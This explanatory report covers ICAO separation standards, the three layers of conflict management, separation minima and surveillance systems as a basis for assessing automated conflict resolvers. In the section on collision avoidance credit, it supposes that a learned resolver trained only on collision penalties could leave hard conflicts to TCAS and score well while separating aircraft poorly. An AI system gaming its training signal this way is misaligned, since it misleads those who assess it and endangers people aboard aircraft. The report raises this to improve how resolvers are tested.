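# ICAO separation standards and layered safety defences as the basis for judging automated aircraft conflict resolution

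## How air traffic control keeps aircraft apart

Air traffic control is a service that people on the ground provide mainly to keep aircraft from colliding. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, writes the rules on which countries base their own. *Air Traffic Management* (2016), ICAO's rulebook for controllers, gives the service two purposes. One is to prevent collisions, both between aircraft and with obstructions on the ground where aircraft taxi, take off and land. The other is to keep traffic moving in good order. Controllers do both largely by managing the distance between aircraft, which they keep at or above a separation minimum. This is the smallest distance, horizontal or vertical, that the rules allow between two controlled aircraft under stated conditions.

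Mid-air collisions are rare, but they usually destroy the aircraft and kill many people. The *Global Action Plan for the Prevention of Airborne Conflict* (2026), from the voluntary safety initiative GAPPAC, notes that ICAO counts them among its five global high-risk categories. GAPPAC expects traffic of all kinds to double within 20 years and the probability of collision to rise faster than the traffic. The probability rises faster because ten aircraft in one piece of airspace make 45 pairs that could meet, while twenty make 190. Engineers have written software, here called a resolver, that proposes or issues manoeuvres to keep such pairs apart. This raises the question of whether rules that ICAO wrote for human controllers can be used to judge a resolver.

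### ICAO and the force of its texts

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, which governments signed in Chicago on 7 December 1944, created ICAO and came into force on 4 April 1947. ICAO now has 193 member states, and 36 of them sit on its Council, which adopts its rules. Article 1 recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its own airspace, so a controller in Fiji takes orders from the Fijian authorities, not from ICAO. Under Article 37, the states promised to work together towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their rules.

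ICAO's texts differ in how binding they are. Standards and Recommended Practices are in the 19 Annexes to the Convention, including Annex 2 on the rules of the air and Annex 11 on air traffic services. ICAO's *SARPs "Notification of Differences" Procedures and PANS Status* defines a Standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for safety or regularity, and a Recommended Practice as one whose uniform application is desirable. Working detail goes into the Procedures for Air Navigation Services (PANS). One of these, PANS-ATM (Doc 4444), is the controllers' rulebook and contains the separation minima they use from day to day. According to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, ICAO began developing guidance manuals in the 1960s to help states apply the Annexes and PANS. One of them explains how planners determine a separation minimum.

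| Text | How it comes about | Duty to tell ICAO of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The Council adopts it by a two-thirds vote | Yes, under Article 38 |
| Recommended Practice | The Council adopts it in the same way | None, though ICAO invites notice where the difference matters for safety |
| PANS, such as Doc 4444 | The Council approves it and recommends it to states | None |
| Guidance manual | ICAO publishes it as advice | None |

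States must also publish significant differences from Standards, Recommended Practices and PANS in their Aeronautical Information Publication, the official handbook for those who fly in their airspace. ICAO holds aircraft operators responsible for knowing these differences.

ICAO estimates that a new provision typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption or approval. The Council then sends a new Annex text to the states. The text takes effect within three months, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of states object. A state that does not change its own rules to match an amended Standard has sixty days from the adoption to notify the Council of the difference or to indicate what it proposes to do. States file their differences electronically, according to *Making SARPs*, an explanation by IFATCA, the international federation of controllers.

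CAAF's *Adoption of Amendment 55 to Annex 11* (2026), a notice from the Fijian aviation authority dated 16 April 2026, sets out an amendment to Fiji's national document on air traffic services. The amendment takes effect on 3 August and applies from 26 November. It is modest, deleting some obsolete references and adjusting definitions. Airservices Australia's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2025) lists Australia's differences from Doc 4444 chapter by chapter.

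Doc 4444 governs real traffic only to the extent that a state has put it into force. ICAO also lets a state set other horizontal minima for circumstances that the document does not cover, provided the level of safety remains assured. A developer who claims that a resolver meets "the ICAO minimum" therefore has to name the airspace, the conditions and the national rule that applies there.

### Flight rules, levels and units

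Pilots fly under one of two sets of rules. Under visual flight rules (VFR), they rely on what they can see outside, and the weather must meet set limits for visibility, distance from cloud and height of the cloud base. Under instrument flight rules (IFR), they can navigate by instruments alone, including through cloud. Airliners normally fly IFR even on a clear day.

Whether a flight operates under IFR or VFR affects which aircraft controllers separate it from. Authorities divide airspace into Classes A to G. In Classes A and B, controllers separate all flights from one another. In Class C, they separate IFR flights from each other and from VFR flights. In Classes D and E, they separate IFR flights from each other but generally not from VFR traffic. An airliner in Class E can therefore encounter a light aircraft that no controller is separating from it, and GAPPAC identifies the spread of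 commercial flights into such airspace as a source of growing risk. A pilot who wants to change from IFR to VFR in flight must use the phrase "cancelling my IFR flight". ICAO forbids controllers from inviting the change, even indirectly.

Pilots and controllers measure horizontal distance in nautical miles (NM), each 1.852 km long, and speed in knots, or nautical miles per hour. A jet at 480 knots covers 8 NM every minute. Most of the world measures vertical distance in feet, and 1,000 ft is about 300 m.

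Altimeters derive height from air pressure, which changes with the weather. Near an airport, pilots usually set the altimeter to the local pressure and read their altitude above mean sea level. Higher up, all pilots set the same reference pressure, 1,013.2 hectopascals, and read a flight level in hundreds of feet, so flight level 350 (FL 350) means 35,000 ft on that setting. The true height of FL 350 rises and falls with the weather, but it does so equally for every aircraft in the area, which preserves the gap between levels.

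### One flight from plan to landing

Each authority declares how many aircraft a piece of airspace or an airport can accept in a given period. Flow managers compare that capacity with the expected demand, typically two to six months ahead, again on the day before, and on the day itself. If demand is too high, they reroute flights, reschedule them or hold them back. They manage the number of aircraft per hour and leave the spacing of individual pairs to controllers.

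The airline files a flight plan no more than 120 hours before the aircraft is due to leave its stand. The plan gives the intended route, speed and level. The first air traffic unit to receive it checks the format and, as far as it can, the accuracy. After the plan is accepted, the pilot still needs a clearance to depart, which is an authorisation to proceed under conditions that a control unit specifies.

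The tower controller directs the aircraft to the runway and clears it for take-off. In cloud or poor visibility, the tower hands the flight to approach control immediately after take-off, or at an agreed point or level. Approach control handles the busy airspace around airports and releases the climbing aircraft to an area control centre, where en-route controllers each look after a block of airspace called a sector. Responsibility for the flight then passes between sectors and centres at points, levels or times that the units have agreed beforehand. Near the destination, the centre releases the aircraft to approach control, which fits it into the queue of arrivals, and the tower takes over for the landing.

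The pilot-in-command remains responsible for conducting the flight safely throughout. A pilot who finds a clearance unsuitable may request another, and accepting a clearance does not excuse breaking other rules. A clearance accounts only for traffic the controller knows about. It also does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid mountains, because preventing collisions with terrain is not an objective of the control service, although special procedures apply when a controller takes an IFR flight off its published route.

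Equipment on board also helps keep aircraft apart. The flight management system stores the route, and the autopilot can follow it. A transponder replies to radar signals from the ground with the aircraft's identity and level. Airliners also carry a collision avoidance system, usually TCAS II, which uses other aircraft's transponders to warn the crew without relying on ground equipment. ICAO treats collision avoidance as the last of three layers of protection, after advance planning and separation by the controller.

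### What a controller can order

A controller can change an aircraft's path by altering its heading, level or speed. An instruction to fly a specific heading is called a vector. To give one, the controller needs a surveillance system, such as radar, that shows where the aircraft is. The controller can also tell the pilot to climb, descend or stay at the current level, and can specify a rate, such as a minimum rate of descent, to keep two climbing or descending aircraft apart.

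Speed control is the slowest of these tools and comes with the most conditions. At FL 250 and above, controllers assign speeds in steps of Mach 0.01, or one hundredth of the speed of sound, and at lower levels in steps of 10 knots. A heavily loaded aircraft at high level may have little room to change speed. ICAO advises controllers not to ask for a steep descent and a speed reduction together, because an aircraft can rarely manage both. On the approach, controllers should limit speed changes to 20 knots, and they should ask for none after the aircraft passes a point 4 NM from the runway threshold, because the crew needs a steady speed for landing.

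The pilot reads route, level, heading and speed instructions back over the radio. The controller listens and must correct any mistake at once. When they communicate by text over a data link, ICAO does not normally require a spoken readback. A crew that cannot comply with a speed or a rate of climb must tell the controller, who then has to find another way to keep the aircraft apart. These exchanges take time, and controllers must issue a clearance early enough for the pilot to act on it.

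### From conflict to collision

Suppose airliner A flies east and airliner B flies north on crossing tracks, both at FL 350 and 480 knots. In this airspace, aircraft must be at least 5 NM apart horizontally or 1,000 ft apart vertically. If B were at FL 340, it would therefore be allowed to pass directly beneath A.

Eight minutes before their closest approach, the aircraft are about 90 NM apart, but their predicted paths bring them within 2 NM of each other. This is a conflict, meaning that the applicable separation minimum may be infringed. The minimum has not yet been infringed, and the controller can remove the conflict by sending B down to FL 340 in good time.

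If nobody acts, A and B approach each other at about 680 knots. About 24 seconds before the closest point, they come within 5 NM of each other. Because they are also at the same level, they no longer meet any separation minimum, and the conflict becomes a loss of separation that lasts about 48 seconds. At the closest point they are still 2 NM (3.7 km) apart, and the passengers may not notice anything.

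A near mid-air collision is a much closer approach than a loss of separation. Studies of collision avoidance usually define it as two aircraft being less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same moment. The horizontal limit is about a sixtieth of 5 NM, so A and B break the separation rule without coming close to a near mid-air collision. A collision is physical contact. Counting losses of separation is therefore a different test from counting near mid-air collisions, and a resolver could do well on the first and still handle the rarest and closest encounters badly.

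Incident reports add a measure that depends on opinion. Pilots and air traffic staff report an "aircraft proximity", or AIRPROX, when they believe that the distance between aircraft and their relative positions and speed may have compromised safety. The definition gives no figure in miles or feet, so two aircraft can lose separation without alarming anyone, and a pilot can report an AIRPROX in airspace where no separation minimum applied. ICAO classifies these events as "risk of collision", "safety not assured", "no risk of collision" or "risk not determined".

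### Rules that assume a person

Under Doc 4444, controllers may not clear a manoeuvre that would reduce the spacing between two aircraft below the applicable minimum. If the type of separation in use is about to fail, they must establish another type before it does. A computer can check a proposed manoeuvre against both requirements if it predicts the aircraft's paths well enough.

Other rules are harder to turn into a test. ICAO wants controllers to apply more than the minimum separation in exceptional circumstances, such as a hijacking or navigation trouble. It does not state how much more, but it also wants them to avoid delaying traffic with excessive separation. A controller may normally clear one aircraft to a level as soon as another reports leaving it, but has to wait longer in severe turbulence or when the two aircraft perform so differently that the gap between them might close.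 Experienced controllers use judgement to apply such rules, and the designer of a resolver has to replace that judgement with explicit criteria or a learned model.

The separation minimum also depends partly on who or what intervenes. ICAO's *ATM Operational Concept Document*, which describes the traffic system ICAO wanted by 2025, requires planners to consider "intervention capability" when they develop minima. This is how well a human or a system detects a conflict, solves it, carries out the solution and monitors the result. ICAO expects it to differ between a control service, an airspace user and an automated system. A distance justified for a human controller could be too short for an automated resolver that fails in unfamiliar ways, or needlessly long for one that reacts faster. The document also gives people an "essential" and, where necessary, "central" role, with responsibility for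 managing the system, monitoring its performance and intervening.

Doc 4444 allows a new safety-significant system to enter service only after a safety risk assessment shows an acceptable level of safety. If the nature of the change means that this level cannot be expressed as a number, the assessors may rely on operational judgement.

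## ICAO's three layers of conflict management and why they are assessed separately

Anyone who assesses a resolver needs to know which part of the protection against collision it supplies. ICAO's operational concept divides that protection into three layers. Delegates at an air navigation conference in Montreal in September 2003 endorsed the concept as a common framework for planning and recommended that ICAO publish it as a manual, according to ICAO's *Report of Committee A to the Conference on Agenda Item 1* (2003). ICAO published the manual, *Global Air Traffic Management Operational Concept (Doc 9854)*, in 2005 as non-binding guidance for states.

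ICAO's three layers together form conflict management, which is meant to limit the risk of collision between aircraft and hazards "to an acceptable level". The hazards include other aircraft, terrain, weather, incompatible activities such as live firing, and wake turbulence, the rough air behind another aircraft. Some risk will always remain, so planners have to decide what level they accept and which layer must achieve that level.

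### Planning, separation and last-moment avoidance

In strategic conflict management, planners reduce the number of conflicts before controllers have to deal with them. They design routes and sectors, match the number of flights to capacity, and arrange the order in which aircraft reach busy points. ICAO uses "strategic" to mean "in advance of tactical", so this work can continue after take-off, particularly on long flights. Airliners A and B were due to cross 2 NM apart at the same level. If a flow manager had held B on the ground for two minutes, B would have been 16 NM further back on its track, and the two would have passed at least 9 NM apart without any action by a controller.

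Separation provision is the tactical work of keeping aircraft away from hazards by at least the applicable minimum. ICAO intends it only for conflicts that planning cannot remove efficiently. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, argued in *Conflict Management* (2003), a paper for the Montreal conference, that such conflicts would always occur. Nobody can control the weather or always forecast it in time, and pilots sometimes have to break off a landing. IFATCA also warned that the new concept would couple the parts of the system more tightly, making it easier for problems to spread between them.

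Collision avoidance has to act once separation provision has failed. If aircraft A and B were heading for the same point and the controller did nothing, TCAS II would tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems*, a 2003 paper by ICAO's secretariat, explains that any method of separation can fail, so collision avoidance would no longer be "an optional extra" in the future system.

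### The four steps of separation provision

ICAO breaks separation provision into four steps, which the controller or system repeats as the traffic develops:

1. **Detect the conflict.** The controller or system compares the current positions and predicted paths of aircraft with the known hazards. A light aircraft that nobody knows about does not enter the calculation.
2. **Formulate a solution.** The solution must keep the aircraft clear of all known hazards, not only the one that caused the conflict. Sending B down to FL 340 is no solution if a third aircraft is already there.
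3. **Implement it.** Someone has to communicate the solution and start the change of path. A correct solution that reaches the crew too late has failed at this step.
4. **Monitor the result.** The controller or system checks that the aircraft does what the solution requires until it has passed the hazard by at least the minimum.

The conflict horizon is ICAO's term for how far ahead to look for conflicts, which is a design choice. A long horizon allows gentler manoeuvres. A jet at 480 knots has to turn about 4.5 degrees to move its path sideways by 5 NM if it has eight minutes, but about 18 degrees if it has only two. But predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach, so a long horizon also produces false alarms. ICAO wants the horizon to extend as far as procedures and information permit, and accepts a shorter one for solving an urgent conflict.

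IFATCA called this description "highly simplistic", because controllers' solutions serve several goals at once. A controller who solves one conflict must not send the aircraft into a live firing area, restrict many other flights unreasonably or disrupt the queue of arrivals. The federation also rejected the idea that separation is a kind of medium-term collision avoidance, because an avoidance manoeuvre deals only with the imminent threat, while a controller has to consider what happens afterwards as well. The objection applies to tests of resolvers. A test with only two aircraft in otherwise empty airspace can measure how well the resolver separates that pair, but not whether its solution creates conflicts for other aircraft.

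### Who is responsible for keeping aircraft apart

A separation distance such as 5 NM is safe only under certain conditions. ICAO therefore ties each minimum to a separation mode, which is an approved set of rules, procedures and conditions for applying that minimum. The mode depends on the required level of safety, the type of hazard, and the qualifications and roles of the people involved. It can also depend on weather and traffic density.

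IFATCA expected the concept to require many new modes and asked how many of them people could manage at once. It also noted that the concept did not explain how an aircraft would change modes, for example when leaving radar coverage. When one mode fails, another may already apply without any change of path. A resolver would need as input the conditions for every mode in its airspace and the current status of each condition.

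Every conflict also needs a separator, the agent responsible for keeping the aircraft away from the hazard. Under ICAO's concept, the separator is either the airspace user, in practice the crew or its company, or a provider of separation services, such as a control centre. The concept does not include software as a separator, so an automated resolver is a tool of one or the other.

To avoid any doubt about who must act, ICAO requires a predetermined separator for each hazard before separation provision begins. The default is the airspace user, unless safety or the design of the system calls for a service. That default differs sharply from present practice in busy airspace, where controllers separate airliners from one another. The predetermined separator can delegate the role for a time, on a condition, known in advance, that ends the delegation. The role then returns to the predetermined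 separator. Several arrangements are possible:

| Arrangement | Who separates the aircraft | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Full separation provision service | The service provider, from all hazards | A control centre keeps the aircraft clear of traffic, storms and terrain |
| Full self-separation | The airspace user, from all hazards | The crew finds and solves all its own conflicts |
| Distributed separation | Different separators for different hazards | The crew avoids storms while the controller handles other aircraft |
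| Cooperative separation | An agent that has accepted the role temporarily | The crew stays clear of one particular aircraft until an agreed point |

Researchers were already studying how to transfer responsibility for separation to the cockpit before the conference met. In *Airborne Separation Assurance Systems*, Brooker (2002) considered full delegation to properly equipped aircraft and tried to work out what research would prove it safe. The European project iFly (2010) later developed an operational concept for after 2025, with traffic at three to six times the level at the time of the project.

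IFATCA warned against assuming that a controller can always take back the job of separating aircraft. Suppose two crews are using accurate onboard equipment to keep their aircraft 2 NM apart, while the controller's display supports only a 5 NM minimum. If the equipment fails, the controller may be unable to tell where the aircraft are relative to each other, and so unable to give useful instructions. Helping one crew could also distract the controller enough to endanger many other flights. The same difficulty arises when an automated resolver works at spacings or traffic levels that a person could not manage. Naming the controller as the fallback then adds little protection, unless tests show that controllers can regain control of the traffic in the time available. IFATCA also objected to making controllers liable for decisions they did not make, though liability depends on national law.

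Minima also depend on intervention capability, which varies with who or what intervenes. This capability depends on the quality of surveillance, communication and navigation, and on the ability to understand a complex situation. ICAO notes that people may simplify a complicated minimum to a single value. A computer could instead apply a minimum that changes with speed or crossing angle.

IFATCA argued that moving responsibility for separation to the cockpit does not necessarily make room for more aircraft, because crews have other work. During a busy phase of flight, they have less time to find and solve conflicts and may need a larger separation minimum than in a quiet one. A service whose only task is separation might be able to use a smaller minimum than the crew. Heavy traffic can lengthen an automated resolver's computing time, and a poor data link can delay its instructions. Its developer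 therefore has to measure its intervention capability under load, as for a human separator.

### Why collision avoidance earns no credit

The central rule for assessing separation provision is that it must reach the required level of safety without counting collision avoidance systems. ICAO's secretariat applied this rule both to setting the required level and to demonstrating that a system meets it.

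An invented case shows how much the rule matters. Suppose that a method of separation, with no avoidance system on board, would lead to 1 collision in 10 million flight hours. The planners' target level of safety, the highest accident rate they accept from this cause, is 5 in a billion flight hours, a figure in common use. The method misses the target by a factor of 20. Now suppose that all the aircraft carry an avoidance system with a risk ratio of 0.05. This ratio is the risk of near mid-air collision with the system divided by the risk without it, as estimated from encounter studies. If the system reduces actual collisions in the same proportion, the calculation becomes:

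10⁻⁷ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour

The method now appears to meet the target exactly, although separation itself has not improved. In a region with 20 million flight hours a year, it would still lead to two collisions a year if the avoidance systems did not work. The rule forbids counting the avoidance system toward the target, so the designers must make the separation method itself better by a factor of 20. The avoidance system then provides additional protection.

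One objection is that the rule ignores real protection. Passengers care about the total risk of collision, and if an avoidance system removes 95% of it, ignoring the system could keep aircraft further apart than necessary and waste fuel and capacity. In 2003, some people wanted airlines that bought avoidance systems to receive smaller separation minima in return, so that the benefit would pay for the equipment. ICAO's secretariat rejected this and proposed instead to count avoidance systems in the safety of air traffic management as a whole, where their value can justify their cost.

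There is a practical reason not to reduce separation minima on the strength of collision avoidance equipment. If the reduction uses up the equipment's safety benefit, any aircraft whose system has failed flies at 20 times the target risk in the example. ICAO's committee reported that the conference accepted the rule "in line with today's understanding", so ICAO could revise it. Until it does, a developer who wants credit for TCAS has to argue for changing the rule.

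IFATCA supported the rule and applied it to avoidance systems on the ground as well as in the air. For everyday control, Doc 4444 similarly requires controllers to give aircraft with TCAS the same service as aircraft without it, and to disregard the equipment when they establish separation. *ACAS* (2013), a guide for controllers on the Aeronautical Journal blog, reproduces the provision.

Collision avoidance still needs its own assessment. The *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011), produced by EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, assesses airborne collision avoidance in European airspace. A safety case is a documented argument that a system meets its safety requirements.

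Because the layers are assessed separately, the developer of a resolver has to report how often the resolver loses separation, and the resulting collision risk, with TCAS switched off. A simulation that includes TCAS and counts only the remaining collisions measures the two systems together. TCAS can also distort the training of learned resolvers. If training penalises only collisions and TCAS prevents most of them, the resolver may learn to leave difficult conflicts to TCAS, because it is rarely penalised for doing so. It could then score well on total collisions while providing poor separation.

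### Independent and compatible

ICAO wants collision avoidance and separation to be both independent and compatible. ICAO's secretariat explained that "independent" means each layer can work without the other. In particular, an avoidance system must not depend on components that provide separation. The layers may still exchange information, so a resolver may receive data on what TCAS is doing.

Two layers are compatible if the activities of one do not compromise those of the other. Separation that works correctly should not set off the avoidance system. A resolver could break this condition without infringing any separation minimum, for example by letting one aircraft climb fast and another descend fast towards levels 1,000 ft apart. Both would level off in time, but TCAS does not take their intended levels into account and may issue an avoidance instruction. IFATCA wanted more work on such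 alerts, especially for smaller minima.

The secretariat also described a harder case, in which a radar fails and controllers must change to a separation mode with a much larger minimum. Many aircraft will already be closer together than the new minimum allows, although no one has made a mistake. Until the controllers have spread them out, the avoidance systems have to prevent collisions among them. A resolver that packs aircraft closely makes this period longer and more dangerous, so its assessment has to include the failure of the equipment that made the close spacing possible.

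Compatibility matters most when TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Once a pilot reports a manoeuvre in response to an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path, under a rule in Doc 4444 that ICAO quoted in a letter to states. ICAO also warned in the letter that manoeuvring against an advisory can reduce the vertical distance between aircraft, particularly when both have coordinating systems. The delegates in Montreal had reason to take this seriously because two aircraft with avoidance systems had collided over Germany on 1 July 2002, and the investigation was still under way.

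A resolver must also stop instructing an aircraft during an advisory, but it may not understand the pilot's spoken report, so receiving advisories automatically would be close to essential. The delegates considered sending them automatically to the controller's display. If states adopted this, ICAO's committee wanted the effects on controllers studied first, and reports sent at least once a second where technically feasible.

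### Layered defences and their common weakness

Safety engineers in many industries rely on several layers of defence. In the 1990s, the British psychologist James Reason popularised the Swiss cheese model, in which each slice is a defence and each hole is a weakness. Some holes are active failures, such as a controller's slip, and others are latent conditions, such as poor staffing or a design fault unnoticed for years. An accident happens when the holes line up. Adding a slice helps because it will usually stop a hazard that has passed through a hole in another.

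The chance that two defences both fail is the chance that one fails multiplied by the chance that the other fails *in those same circumstances*. The picture can encourage readers to multiply the average failure rates instead, which is correct only if the failures are independent. A common cause, a single event that defeats both defences, can make the true figure much higher than this product.

The earlier example made this assumption. If whatever caused separation to fail also disables the avoidance system in 10% of the dangerous encounters, and the risk ratio is still 0.05 in the other 90%, the combined ratio is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145. The collision rate becomes 14.5 per billion flight hours, nearly three times the target. Even if the avoidance system worked perfectly in the other 90% of encounters, the rate would be 10 per billion, still twice the target.

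Such causes exist in air traffic. According to the reference article *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, systems that meet ICAO's ACAS II standard, such as TCAS II, cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder and give no advice about one whose transponder does not report altitude. Controllers depend heavily on the same transponder. On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over Brazil at the same flight level, killing all 154 people in the Boeing. Brazilian investigators found that the business jet's transponder had stopped transmitting. The controllers lost the jet's reported altitude, and neither aircraft's avoidance system warned its crew.

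With present equipment, the layers are therefore not as independent as ICAO asks. A wrong altitude report can mislead both the controller and TCAS, and the same crew has to carry out both the clearance and the advisory. Giving collision avoidance no credit when setting a separation minimum does not remove these shared causes of failure, but it stops planners from basing the minimum on failure probabilities multiplied as if the layers were independent.

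A resolver may introduce further common causes of failure. The average risk ratio of TCAS is based on a particular mix of encounters, and the encounters that a resolver fails to solve will not be representative of that mix. They may involve unusual geometry or a late reversal of the resolver's own instructions, and TCAS may also do worse in them. Many new designs also rely on the positions that aircraft broadcast through ADS-B. If an avoidance system relied on the same broadcasts, one false position could defeat both layers. ICAO's committee recorded that the Montreal delegates agreed that anyone choosing surveillance technology should assess the consequences for collision avoidance.

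## Separation minima and the surveillance and communication they depend on

Airliners A and B had to stay at least 5 NM apart, a minimum that applied because a controller could see both on a surveillance display and speak to both crews by radio. Over an ocean, far from land, the same two aircraft might need 15 NM or as much as 50 NM. On the approach to a busy runway, 2.5 NM could be enough. ICAO sets all these distances in Doc 4444 and attaches conditions to each.

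The document changes almost every year. Amendment 12, which applied from 28 November 2024, revised the surveillance-based minima. ICAO (2025) lists Amendment 13, dated 27 November 2025, and ICAO's *Products and Services Catalogue* (2026) lists Amendment 14, dated 26 November 2026. IFATCA's *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026) describes Amendment 14 as a revision of data link procedures and radio phrases and mentions no new separation distances.

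### Vertical and horizontal minima

Below FL 290, the vertical minimum is 1,000 ft. From FL 290 upwards, the basic minimum is 2,000 ft because altimeters are less precise in thin air. A pressure error of 1 hectopascal shifts the reading by about 27 ft near sea level and 88 ft at FL 350. Most busy airspace now has a reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), which lets controllers use 1,000 ft up to FL 410. Each aircraft needs approval for this, based on accurate altimeters and an autopilot that holds its level closely. B could pass 1,000 ft beneath A at FL 340 only if both had that approval.

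ICAO's separation panel is studying whether to extend RVSM to FL 430, according to *Report of the IFATCA Representative* (Perks, 2026). Controllers would then have to handle a mix of aircraft with and without approval for the higher levels, and conflict detection tools would need updating.

Horizontal minima depend on surveillance and on communication. Beyond the range of ordinary VHF voice radio, two performance standards matter. RCP 240, a standard of required communication performance, allows 240 seconds for an exchange between controller and pilot. RNP 4 and RNP 2, standards of required navigation performance, require an aircraft to stay within 4 or 2 NM of its intended path for at least 95% of the flight time. Doc 4444, as amended to November 2024, contains these minima:

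| Minimum | Where it applies | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft vertical | Below FL 290, and up to FL 410 in RVSM airspace | RVSM approval from FL 290 upwards |
| 2,000 ft vertical | At higher levels, or where RVSM does not apply | None beyond normal altimetry |
| 5 NM | Default with radar, multilateration or ADS-B | The controller has identified both aircraft |
| 3 NM | Where the national authority prescribes it | The surveillance system is good enough at that location |
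| 2.5 NM | Between successive aircraft on the same final approach, within 10 NM of the runway threshold | Eight conditions on runway, equipment and people |
| 15 NM | Surveillance with slower communication, no fixed tracks needed | RCP 240 and a backup means of communication |
| 19 NM lateral | Parallel, non-intersecting or intersecting tracks without VHF voice | RNP 4 or RNP 2, RCP 240, backup communication, and alerts when an aircraft leaves its track |
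| 15 NM lateral | Parallel or non-intersecting tracks without VHF voice | As for 19 NM, plus low traffic density or measured low deviation rates |
| 17 NM longitudinal | Same track, or tracks crossing at less than 90°, without VHF voice | As for 19 NM |
| 14 NM longitudinal | As for 17 NM, but crossing at less than 45° | As for 19 NM |

Under ICAO rules, the national authority decides whether controllers may use 3 NM separation instead of 5 NM. It must consider how accurately the equipment shows an aircraft's position, how far the aircraft is from the radar and the scale of the display.

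The 2.5 NM minimum has the longest list of conditions. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers 2.5 NM in 64 seconds, so the one in front has about a minute to land and leave the runway. ICAO therefore requires all of the following:

1. Data and analysis prove that landing aircraft occupy the runway for no more than 50 seconds on average.
2. Braking is good, and slush, snow or ice does not slow aircraft leaving the runway.
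3. The surveillance system updates at least every 5 seconds and has suitable resolution and displays.
4. The tower controller can see the runway and its exits, directly or through ground surveillance.
5. No larger wake turbulence minimum applies.
6. The controller watches approach speeds closely and adjusts them when necessary.
7. Pilots and operators know that crews must leave the runway promptly.
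8. The state has published the procedures.

Only the third condition concerns the equipment that measures the distance, so snow can rule out the 2.5 NM minimum even when every radar is working. ICAO's panel is now developing separate values, such as 2.6 or 2.9 NM, for pairs of aircraft types, based on how long each type occupies the runway. Perks warns that these values could increase controllers' workload unless controllers have suitable tools.

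### Wake turbulence and visual separation

The wake of a heavy aircraft can roll a smaller one. On approach and departure, the minimum separation for wake turbulence often exceeds the surveillance minimum. ICAO's traditional wake scheme sorts aircraft mainly by maximum take-off mass: light up to 7 tonnes, medium up to 136 tonnes, and heavy above that. The largest types, such as the Airbus A380, form a "super" category.

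| Aircraft in front | Heavy behind | Medium behind | Light behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 5 NM | 7 NM | 8 NM |
| Heavy | 4 NM | 5 NM | 6 NM |
| Medium | No wake minimum | No wake minimum | 5 NM |

A newer scheme sorts aircraft into seven groups, with minima from 3 to 8 NM. Both schemes apply when one aircraft flies directly behind another, or crosses behind it, at the same altitude or less than 1,000 ft below. They also apply to aircraft using the same runway, or parallel runways less than 760 m apart.

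On final approach, controllers can convert these distances into times. In still air, a following aircraft with an airspeed of 140 knots covers a 5 NM minimum in about 129 seconds. Against a 40-knot headwind it needs 180 seconds, so the airport lands fewer aircraft per hour. If the controller keeps the 129 seconds instead, the aircraft can follow at about 3.6 NM. ICAO requires an automation system to calculate this distance for each pair of aircraft from the landing order, the wind and suitable margins, and to display it to the controller. Software therefore already calculates a minimum in daily operations, although a person still applies it.

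Under visual separation, controllers or pilots keep aircraft apart by sight instead of by a measured distance. Near an airport, Doc 4444 lets controllers reduce the usual minima if the tower controller can see both aircraft continuously, if each crew can see the other aircraft, or if the crew behind has the aircraft ahead in sight and can maintain its own spacing. Away from the airport, a state may also permit a crew to climb or descend while keeping its own separation from one other aircraft, but only in Class D and E airspace, in daylight and good weather, and with the agreement of both pilots. An automated resolver has no distance to check in these cases. It would need confirmation that the crew had reported the right aircraft in sight and had accepted the task of maintaining separation.

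### How surveillance systems find an aircraft

**Primary radar** sends radio pulses in a narrow beam from a rotating antenna. The aircraft's skin reflects some of the energy, and the radar measures how long the echo takes to return. Radio waves travel 300 m per microsecond, so an echo that returns after one millisecond has made a round trip of 300 km, and the aircraft is 150 km (81 NM) away. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The aircraft needs no equipment, but the echo contains neither its identity nor its altitude. Rain, hills and wind turbines can hide an aircraft or produce false echoes. Two aircraft at the same range can also merge into one echo if both are inside the beam. A beam 1.4° wide is about 1 NM across at 40 NM from the antenna, but nearly 5 NM across at 200 NM.

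**Secondary radar** sends a signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies. The radar calculates the range from the time between signal and reply, after subtracting the transponder's known delay. Modern monopulse antennas can find the bearing from a single reply by comparing how strongly different parts of the antenna receive it. The reply contains a four-digit code or the altitude. A newer form, Mode S, addresses each aircraft individually, which prevents many of the overlapping replies that interfere with older systems. The altitude comes from the aircraft's altimetry, so the radar cannot detect an error in it. If the transponder fails, only primary radar can detect the aircraft, and many areas have no primary radar.

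Multilateration locates an aircraft by comparing when several fixed receivers pick up the same transponder signal. The difference between the arrival times at two receivers places the aircraft on a curved surface. A third and fourth receiver each add another surface, and the aircraft is where the surfaces meet. Three receivers are enough if the altitude is already known. A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond adds about 30 m of error to each distance. Accuracy declines quickly outside the area that the receivers enclose, because the surfaces cross at shallow angles there.

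With **ADS-B**, an aircraft determines its own position, usually by satellite navigation, and broadcasts it about twice a second. The broadcast also includes the aircraft's identity, altitude, velocity and indicators of how reliable the position is. Receivers on the ground or on satellites pick it up, so ADS-B works even over oceans, where radars can't be built. Aircraft with "ADS-B In" can also receive other aircraft's broadcasts. US lawmakers considered making ADS-B In compulsory after the 2025 collision at Washington.

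These are typical figures for well-maintained systems:

| System | Position accuracy | Update interval | Main causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary radar | About 100 m in range and 0.1° to 0.2° in bearing | 4 to 5 s near airports, 10 to 12 s en route | Terrain, weather, weak echoes |
| Secondary radar | Tens of metres in range and under 0.1° in bearing | As for primary radar | Missing transponder, overlapping replies, wrong altitude |
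| Multilateration | Tens of metres inside the receiver network | About 1 s | Lost receivers, clock errors, missing transponder |
| ADS-B | Tens of metres | About 0.5 s between broadcasts, often longer on the display | Interference with satellite navigation, faulty aircraft equipment |

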